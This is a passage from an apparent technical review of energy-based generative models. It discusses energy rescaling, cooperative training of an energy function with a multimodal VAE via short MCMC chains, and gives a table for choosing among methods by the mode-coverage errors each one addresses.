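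On CIFAR-10, the energy function reduced the FID from 32.0 to 23.0 with small networks, but only from 20.2 to 19.3 with larger ones. On small versions of ImageNet photographs, it reduced the FID from 19.4 to 13.9 with small networks and from 21.0 to 20.3 with larger ones.

Arbel and colleagues multiply the energy by 100 before running the chains, so these samples do not come from the model as trained. With this scaling, an energy difference of 0.05 changes the probability by a factor of 148 instead of 1.05. Part of the scaling may correct for an energy function that regularisation has made too flat. The FIDs show that the energy ranks samples usefully, but not that its values give the right probabilities.

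### Pairing energies with autoencoders in 2026

Cooperative training still uses short Markov chains but starts them at the generator's samples. The chains revise those samples, and both networks learn from the result. *Learning Multimodal Energy-Based Model with Multimodal Variational Auto-Encoder via MCMC Revision* (Cui, Lao and Yu, 2026) applies this to examples that combine several types of data, such as a photograph and its caption. "Multimodal" in the title refers to types of data, not modes of a distribution.

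Their system trains a VAE's generator and encoder alongside the energy function:

1. The generator produces a complete example from one shared input, and a short chain moves it towards lower energy.
2. The encoder estimates which input would produce a real example, and another short chain improves the estimate.
3. The energy function learns to separate real examples from revised ones, while the generator and encoder learn from both.

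If the chains ran to convergence, the generator would minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g) + \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_g),$$

apart from extra terms involving its inputs. Both are forward KLs, so they penalise a generator that misses a mode of either the data or the energy function much more than MEG's reverse KL does. Learning directly from real examples also means that a dropped mode continues to provide a training signal.

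The shared input matters because separate generators can produce spurious combinations. PolyMNIST, one of the datasets, shows the same digit in five different styles, and five independent generators would all produce the same digit only once in 10,000 attempts. When Cui and colleagues replaced the shared generator with independent ones, the energy function's loss fluctuated strongly, even with more chain steps.

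The full system produced realistic and consistent examples. On bird photographs and captions, its FID was 24.3, compared with 26.0 for a VAE that refines its images with a diffusion model. But the chains shown for PolyMNIST changed the generator's samples only modestly over 30 steps, so a spurious mode far from those samples could remain, as it could with ordinary short chains.

### Choosing a method

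If the only goal is to generate varied samples, a GAN such as R3GAN is simpler than MEG and covers StackedMNIST about as well. Adding an energy function makes more sense when its scores are useful or when an existing generator makes too many bad samples.

| Situation | Method to consider | Error it mainly addresses | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| You need fast samples and an energy score | MEG | Dropped modes | Spurious modes, using long chains in image space |
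| You need the generator's density as well | One-way flow | Dropped modes, and spurious modes that the generator sometimes visits | Accuracy of the approximate determinant |
| Energies diverge during joint training | Bidirectional bounds | Unstable energies, which can distort mode weights | Results with different networks, and spurious modes |
| A VAE covers the data but makes poor images | VAEBM | Spurious modes | Mode proportions and longer chains |
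| A finished GAN makes some bad samples | Discriminator-driven latent sampling | Spurious samples | Recall, because missing modes stay missing |
| You are training a new GAN and can run chains for each sample | Generalized energy-based model | Spurious samples and wrong proportions | Recall, and the effect of rescaling the energy |
| Each example combines several types of data | Cui and colleagues' cooperative training | Inconsistent combinations and dropped modes | Mode counts and longer chains |
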